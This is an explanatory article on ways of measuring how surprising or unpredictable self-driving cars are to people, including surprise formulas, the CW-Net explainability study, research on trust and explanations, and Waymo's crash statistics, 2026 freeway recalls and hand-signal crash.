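Suppose a driver is following a robotaxi towards a green light and thinks there is a 90% chance that it will drive through and a 10% chance that it will stop. Driving through has a surprisal of 0.11, and stopping has a surprisal of 2.30. Bayesian surprise can pick up the event before the robotaxi stops. If the robotaxi starts to brake and the driver now puts the chance of a stop at 80%, the Bayesian surprise is $0.8\ln 8 + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.9}$, or about 1.36.

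Both formulas also give high scores to events that surprise nobody. If a car could pull into any of ten equally likely parking spaces, its choice has a surprisal of 2.30, the same as the stop at the green light. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported no surprise when the most expected outcome occurred. They therefore propose Residual Information, which subtracts the surprisal of the most likely outcome from that of the actual outcome. The choice of parking space then scores 0 and the stop scores 2.20.

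Bayesian surprise is misleading when evidence shows which of several expected outcomes is happening. Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on, and the driver behind thinks it's equally likely to be changing lanes or to have had its indicator left on by mistake. When the car starts to move across, the driver's estimate of the chance of a lane change rises from 50% to 99%. Bayesian surprise is 0.64, even though the driver was ready for either outcome. The researchers' other new measure, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely beforehand and have become more likely. It gives 0 for the lane change and 1.66 for the braking robotaxi.

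Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, a car cutting in sharply and a car stopping abruptly partway through a right turn. As they intended, antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did. Its peaks grew when they compared current beliefs with older ones, so two scores are comparable only if both use the same time gap. The demonstration shows that the formulas can detect sudden manoeuvres, but it included no ratings from people, so it doesn't show that the scores match how surprised anyone felt.

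### Whose beliefs go into the formula

Both formulas should use the observer's beliefs, but nobody can measure a driver's probabilities several times a second, so researchers usually substitute a forecasting model's. Waymo's model takes in the map, the traffic lights and the tracked movements of other road users. A pedestrian behind a parked van has much less information, while a safety driver who has spent weeks in the same car may know habits of the car that the model doesn't capture. Retraining can also make the model's predictions differ from what the public expects. If a fleet of robotaxis keeps stopping in odd places and developers add those recordings to the training data, the model will learn to predict the stops, but a visitor to the city will still be surprised.

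*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes testing a car's predictability with observers or estimating it from how far the car's movements differ from those of human drivers. The second method is cheaper, but it treats unusual behaviour as unpredictable. A car that waits exactly three seconds at every stop sign drives unlike most people, but its safety driver could soon learn to predict the wait.

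Later work has compared surprise measures with human judgements of how interactive a scene is, not how surprising it is. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) change one car's past movements and measure how much a forecasting model's predictions for the other road users shift. Five annotators each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes and chose the more interactive one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to rank all the test scenes. Their best measure had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with that ranking, while simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest road user, scored below 0.3.

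A busy junction can be highly interactive without surprising anyone, so this result supports the measure only indirectly. The reward model and the measure are also both built on motion prediction, so they may share mistakes that the annotators would not make.

Mao (2026), in *Comparing Waymo’s ‘Surprise’-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, tested all four measures on cut-ins recorded on German highways. Mao assumed that each vehicle would keep its current velocity instead of using a trained forecasting model. Time headway, the gap in seconds to the vehicle in front, identified the cut-ins labelled as risky with an average precision of 0.982. The best surprise measure, Antithesis, scored 0.949, and Residual Information scored 0.781. Mao concludes that surprise doesn't capture how urgent a situation is. Because the labels recorded risk, the comparison can't show which measure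 best reflects what drivers found unexpected.

The formulas also don't measure how people react after the first moment. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of unexpected behaviour by in-vehicle systems, separates surprise from confusion and frustration. Surprise is brief because the reason for the behaviour soon becomes clear. When the reason stays unclear, the person remains confused, and frustration arises if the behaviour also blocks what they are trying to do. For example, a passenger whose car brakes hard is surprised if a dog then runs out, but confused if nothing appears. Both stops can have the same surprisal, but only the unexplained one leaves the passenger unable to predict the next.

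An evaluator can measure surprise more directly by pausing a video just before the car acts and asking each person to divide 100 points among a few possible actions. The evaluator then calculates surprisal from the points that person gave to the action the car took. Every action must get at least one point, which limits surprisal to 4.6, because an action with zero probability would have infinite surprisal. Comparing these scores with the forecasting model's scores on the same clips shows whether the model can stand in for that group. Asking people why they think the car acted as it did can separate surprise from confusion.

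### Mistaken beliefs about a real car

A person can also predict a car's behavior correctly for the wrong reason, and the prediction will fail once circumstances change. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) to show supervisors what a driving model is responding to. They described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, released in 2024 and published in *Nature* in September 2026.

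MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains how CW-Net fits into the middle of an existing planner:

1. The planner turns camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene, as it did before.
2. CW-Net reads this summary and estimates which named concepts apply, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts when it chooses a path.
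4. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car while it drives.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the study's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of that of leading algorithms.

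Because the planner uses the concepts to choose its path, the display can't show a reason that had no effect on the driving. A separate language model that writes explanations afterwards could give such a reason. But CW-Net's display can only show reasons from a fixed list of concepts, and a concept can be active when the thing it names is absent, so what the supervisor sees may differ from what is on the road.

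That difference was useful when the team tested CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver believed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. A driver who blamed the cone would have expected the problem at all roadworks but not on a clear road.

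In another test, the driver's mistaken belief was more dangerous. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner took the cyclist into account. The display indicated that it did not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that emergency braking stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the explanation, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

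The car had stopped every time, so someone who watched only its movements would have had good reason to trust it. The explanation lowered the driver's trust and gave it a better basis. This is a counterexample to the worry that explanations only reassure people, but it comes from one experienced safety driver and an experimental planner with known gaps. The test also did not show that the extra caution would have prevented a crash, because the backup braking was working.

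The team also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do. Online participants can concentrate on the display, whereas a safety driver also has to watch the road. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to show that people gain the insight early enough to intervene reliably.

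### Whether understandable errors preserve trust

Developers sometimes hope that people will forgive a car for mistakes they might have made themselves. Two laboratory experiments from 2006 support part of this idea. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, the researchers also varied whether its errors were misses or false alarms. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

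This form of under-trust can lower people's accuracy. Suppose an aid is right on 80% of difficult trials and a person working alone is right on 60%. Someone who ignores the aid on a random half of these trials, because it made a silly mistake earlier, gets 70% right instead of the 80% they would get by always following it.

Driving is less clear-cut, because a supervisor doesn't know how accurate the model is in difficult conditions. If the model misses a pedestrian in plain daylight, the supervisor may be right to trust it less, since it may be relying on cues the supervisor hasn't thought of. Extra caution everywhere is reasonable until someone finds the cause.

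Understandable errors can also lead people to keep trusting a car when they shouldn't. A supervisor who sees the car miss a pedestrian in a dark coat may think "I would have missed her too" and go on relying on it after dark. If the car misses every such pedestrian, that continued reliance makes a collision more likely. Error consistency can be used to identify mistakes that people and a detector share, but not to decide whether a supervisor should rely on the detector.

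Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who had used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta on real roads. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The researchers searched for passages that mentioned both a driving task and the driver's sense of safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted or expected. Some of the same researchers later turned this condition, called "tracking", into a score for planned paths. The table adds up the study's counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

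| What the driver reported | Car acted as expected | Car did not act as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the system | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Unexpected behaviour was clearly associated with feeling unsafe, but in 13 of the 50 passages about safety and unexpected behaviour, the driver still felt safe. Some drivers explained that they could take over quickly. One kept a foot almost permanently on the accelerator to override sudden braking. That driver felt safe because they were ready for the car's mistakes, so they could still have a low opinion of the car. Another was impressed when the system moved into a lane that looked slower but turned out to be faster. That driver may come to assume that the next strange manoeuvre also has a good reason, which would be over-trust if it doesn't.

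The zero in the table is less striking than it looks, because a person who says they felt unsafe will usually describe something the car did wrong. The participants were also volunteers for a test programme, recruited through social media, and were probably more tolerant than most drivers. The interviews didn't separate understandable errors from baffling ones, or record whether the drivers' trust was warranted. They do suggest that people's confidence depends on whether they can correct an error as well as on whether they understand it, and a passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no pedals to correct one with.

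### Explanations that contain errors

Explanations can affect trust even when the driving stays the same. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car always drove accurately and lawfully. Each participant watched nine scenarios three times. In one version, the car correctly explained what it was doing and why. In another, it described its action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and in the third, it got both wrong.

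Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and more inclined to take control. They also lowered ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. These effects were larger when the errors were more serious or when people considered the situation more harmful.

Whether those lower ratings were a mistake depends on where the explanation came from. If a separate program wrote it, a wrong reason is a fault in that program and only weak evidence about the driving. If it described what the planner used, as CW-Net's does, a wrong reason means the planner chose a good path for a bad reason and may fail next time. The participants could hardly have known which kind of explanation they were seeing. Seeing three versions of the same drive may also have made the errors more noticeable than on a single journey.

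Accurate explanations can also unsettle people if they reveal that the car has misread the scene. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people wearing virtual reality headsets rode as passengers in a driving simulator and heard spoken explanations. Some explanations were vague enough to hide the car's perception errors. Others were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", and exposed either a few errors or many.

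With specific explanations, people felt less safe and more anxious when they heard more errors. Overall, people did not feel significantly safer or less safe with vague explanations than with specific ones. Omeiza and colleagues point out that some errors, such as mistaking a van for a bus, have no consequences, and that passengers, who can't intervene, may not benefit from hearing about them. Remote operators might, because the errors could help them recognise when to take over.

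One worry is that explanations raise trust without raising safety, and a company that wants calm passengers has an incentive to leave errors out of them. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had similar positive effects to real ones. Kaufman and colleagues describe studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a finding that non-experts tend to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. Their own participants did react to errors, perhaps because most people know enough about driving to notice when a car gives a wrong reason for slowing down.

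### Testing an explanation on the car's failures

Kaufman and colleagues' design isolates the effect of the explanation. But the car never drove badly, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice when it does. Testing whether trust is warranted requires situations in which the car would fail.

Suppose people without explanations rely on the car in 70% of the situations it can handle and 70% of those it can't. The table compares two explanations, assuming the car can handle 90% of situations.

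| | Rely on the car when it copes | Rely on the car when it fails | Rely on the car overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reassuring explanation | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 84% |

In a survey of overall trust, the reassuring explanation would score higher than the informative one, even though it makes people more likely to rely on the car just before it fails. The informative explanation reduces both under-trust and over-trust.

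A sound experiment would compare a real explanation with no explanation and with a placebo, which is a fluent sentence that carries no information about the planner's decision. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Before seeing what happens, participants should predict what the car will do next and say whether they would take over. For safety drivers, the evaluator also has to record when they act, because a correct decision can come too late. At 15 metres per second, a driver who needs two extra seconds to read a display travels another 30 metres before braking.

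## Comparing the measurements with what happens on the road

Once a driverless car carries passengers, its record on public roads shows how much the earlier scores missed. Crash statistics cover only part of that record because they leave out the times when a car did something unexpected without hitting anything. The two parts can differ widely, as they did for Waymo in 2026. Its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but California banned them from its freeways in November.

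### Waymo's crash rate and its benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
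| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row works out to about 3 crashes, against the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using an official estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The company also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British and UN rules.

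The independent finding of 68% fewer crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The method probably understates Waymo's advantage a little, since many human drivers don't report crashes that they should.

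The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out a bias in the other direction. Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people could get hurt. It also notes that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own benchmark also covers only surface streets, so neither comparison shows how safe the cars are on freeways, where they broke people's expectations most conspicuously.

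### Eleven entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes 13 incidents in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in response. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo paused freeway rides in May, issued the recall in June and resumed them in July.

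The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Improving the software's score for detecting cones would address only the first cause.

The changes didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past a police traffic break in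 San Francisco the next day.

In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across every lane with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by one after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. Hogan argues that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following. A driver who has never heard of a traffic break can still work out what the police want.

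On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Recall 26E087 concerns hand signals.

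### The hand-signal crash of 8 May

The second recall followed a crash at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

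A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same event, although the copy gives the month but not the day. According to the report, an officer in Austin had directed the other driver into the junction. The Waymo car, travelling at 8 mph, slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed towing.

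The car broke a normative expectation, because a driver stopped by an officer should wait until the officer releases them, even if a lorry blocks the view. It also broke an empirical one, because drivers the officer waves through expect the stopped cars to stay put. An informed observer would remember the signal from a few seconds earlier and would not think it sensible to move off, however clear the junction looked.

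Most of the scores described so far would probably have missed the mistake or detected it for the wrong reason. The displacement in the table is calculated by assuming that the car pulls away at one metre per second squared up to 8 mph while the recorded driver waits for five seconds.

| Score | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | No fault | Leaves out people whom neither lidar nor radar picks up, and doesn't grade hand signals |
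| Average displacement error | About 5.3 m | Large in this scene, but adds only 1 mm to an average over 5,000 scenes |
| Rater Feedback Score | Probably no fault | The test starts when the event first becomes visible, and the car did stop for the officer |
| EPDMS | Zero, or close to perfect | Depends on whether the car hits anything within four seconds |
| DriveJudge | Depends on a collision or near miss | Has no rule for hand signals, and a two-second clip may not show the officer |
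| Comparison with NIEON, Waymo's attentive driver | Grades only the late braking | The simulated driver copies the car's movements up to the conflict, so it has moved off too |
| Surprisal from a forecasting model | Low | Without the signal, the model expects the car to go |

EPDMS could even give the mistake a higher score than waiting, because its inputs are the map and the positions of road users, which don't include an officer's instructions. If the other car arrived after the four-second test ended, moving off could earn full marks, while waiting could earn no credit for progress and score 11/16, or 0.69.

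If a forecasting model assigns an 80% chance to the stopped car moving off, the surprisal when it does is 0.22, compared with 3.9 for an oncoming driver who thought the chance was 2%.

A test with people would have been more likely to catch the error. Evaluators could show drivers the video starting before the officer's signal, pause it once the officer is hidden, and ask whether the car should move. A closed-loop test could hide the officer for different lengths of time and require the car to wait. It should include a case in which the officer has finished and left, because otherwise a car that never moved again would pass the test.

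Someone has to think of such a test first, and an earlier recall could have suggested it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December 2025, describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but set off again before the buses turned off their flashing lights or folded in their stop arms. The software faults may be unrelated, but in both cases a car stopped correctly and then moved too soon. An evaluator who grouped failures by the expectation they broke, instead of by the object involved, would have had a reason to test responses to hand signals five months before the crash.

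The driving model isn't always the source of the error in such records. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus's signals were active. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so passing it was common behaviour even though it was illegal.

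### Stopping when nobody expects it

Cars can also stop when people don't expect them to. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says that NHTSA investigated Tesla for four years over phantom braking (braking for no visible reason). It also cites a TechCrunch report on dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Comparisons of crash rates leave out such injuries when there is no collision.

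Unexpected braking can also lead the driver behind to hit the car. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo car was doing | Hits from behind |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
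| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Half of these cars were waiting at a sign or light, where following drivers should expect a stop. The share of rear-end crashes is also large partly because there are fewer crashes of other kinds. In Waymo's figures up to June 2026, 88 of about 183 injury crashes (48%) were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. For human drivers over the same distance, the expected figures are 169 of about 1,024 (17%). Waymo had 48% fewer of these collisions than expected for human drivers, and the reduction in other crashes was much larger.

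By a rough estimate, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit anyone else, despite that reduction. The figures count a car whether it was in front or behind. Two-car collisions have one vehicle in each position, so human drivers would have been in front in about 85 of the 169 cases. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports IIHS's finding that Waymo's cars ran into the back of others 91% less often than human drivers did. If that also holds for injury crashes, Waymo's cars were in front in about 80 of their 88 cases, close to the 85 for human drivers. The crash record therefore gives no sign that odd braking causes many extra injuries, though it could cause a few.

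Blame in a single crash depends on both drivers. Suppose a car follows another at 15 metres per second with a one-second gap. Its driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the follower stops with 6 metres to spare. If the car in front brakes at 7 metres per second squared for an object that isn't there, the follower hits it. The follower was too close in both cases, but would not have crashed without the needless hard braking.

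To judge a case where a car brakes and is hit from behind, an evaluator needs to know how hard it braked, what it was braking for and how closely the other car was following. Understanding AI found two possible cases of phantom braking before a rear-end crash. In one, the car had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In the other, it started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why.

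A badly placed stop can also cause a crash between other vehicles. A Waymo car stopped in a lane of US 101, and a car steering around it hit a pickup truck. Nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police data on human drivers don't count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the two rates comparable, but it removes the crashes most likely to reveal the harm from stopping in the wrong place.

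### Early warnings and overall outcomes

People who judge driving models by outcomes start with the size of the safety benefit. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles on city streets than with human drivers, or 841 fewer in total. If a regulator takes the cars off those streets because of an odd mistake and people drive the same miles instead, more people will probably get hurt. Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect automated cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the human record.

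Others think that a better average isn't enough. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars "need to be held to a higher standard" before they become widespread. One argument for a higher standard is that unexpected behaviour can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, but they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in under six weeks. The crash rate might not have revealed that fault until a car hit a road worker.

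A fleet can also repeat one mistake across many cars because its robotaxis share similar software. Thousands of them may fail in the same way at a road closure, whereas a person who misunderstands the closure affects one car.

NHTSA already treats unexpected behaviour as grounds for an investigation. It opened one into Waymo in 2024 after 22 reports of possible traffic violations or other unexpected behaviour (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The agency closed it after Waymo updated its software. Seventeen of the 22 reports involved collisions, but people are much more likely to report a collision than a strange manoeuvre, so the reports don't show that most unexpected behaviour ends in a collision.

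The crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they are weak evidence of how safe the cars are there. California's response fits the evidence, since it banned the cars from the roads where they kept failing and let them stay on the streets where they have a strong record. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

School buses are a harder case, because the failures happened on city streets, where the cars' overall crash rate is low. Someone who counts only outcomes would keep the cars running while engineers fix the fault, which is roughly what happened after the December recall. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A low crash rate is a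 reason to allow time for a repair, but a weaker one once the repair has failed and the cars keep making the same mistake.

### Linking unexpected behaviour to later crashes

The early-warning argument depends on whether a given kind of surprise tends to lead to harm. For any one kind,

$$\text{expected crashes} = N \times f \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of times the cars meet the situation, $f$ is the share of those times in which they do the unexpected thing, and $c$ is the chance that doing it causes a crash.

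For closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, the recall documents list 11 entries and no collisions. If the entries were independent, that result would be consistent with a $c$ as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. Entries into the same construction zone aren't fully independent, so the evidence is even weaker. Showing that $c$ is below 1% would take about 300 entries without a collision, and nobody should collect those on a real road. Engineers can instead recreate each entry in simulation, vary the positions of workers and vehicles, and count how often the car would hit someone.

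To estimate $f$, evaluators need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered, including those they handled correctly. A raw count of failures can mislead when the amount of driving changes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its analysis found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August 2026, so the 11 entries in the autumn could mean a lower rate than the 13 in the spring. Outsiders can't tell without the number of closed lanes encountered, or at least the cars' freeway mileage.

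Counting the same failures among human drivers would show which ones are specific to the cars. Roadside cameras at construction zones and police-controlled junctions could record how often the cars and human drivers enter a closed lane or start moving too early. Crash databases can't supply these counts, because most such mistakes by people don't cause a crash and aren't reported.

Software updates can test whether fixing a behaviour also prevents crashes. Waymo rolled out its hand-signal update between mid-September and 6 November. During the rollout, it could have compared cars with and without the update at similar junctions, counting early departures first and then crashes. Crashes of this kind are so rare that the comparison might have to combine many updates. If early departures fell but crashes didn't, even with enough data to detect a change, early departures would be a poor predictor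 of crashes.

To find out whether the scores give useful warnings, a company would have to calculate them for each software version before release and keep the results. Researchers could then check whether cars running versions with more surprising braking were later rear-ended more often per mile in similar traffic. They should define the categories of behaviour before seeing the crashes, because almost any crash can look predictable afterwards. Each record should include the software version, the speed, the distance to the nearest person and any instruction from a remote employee.

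Federal rules don't provide most of this. They require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had disclosed its driverless miles.
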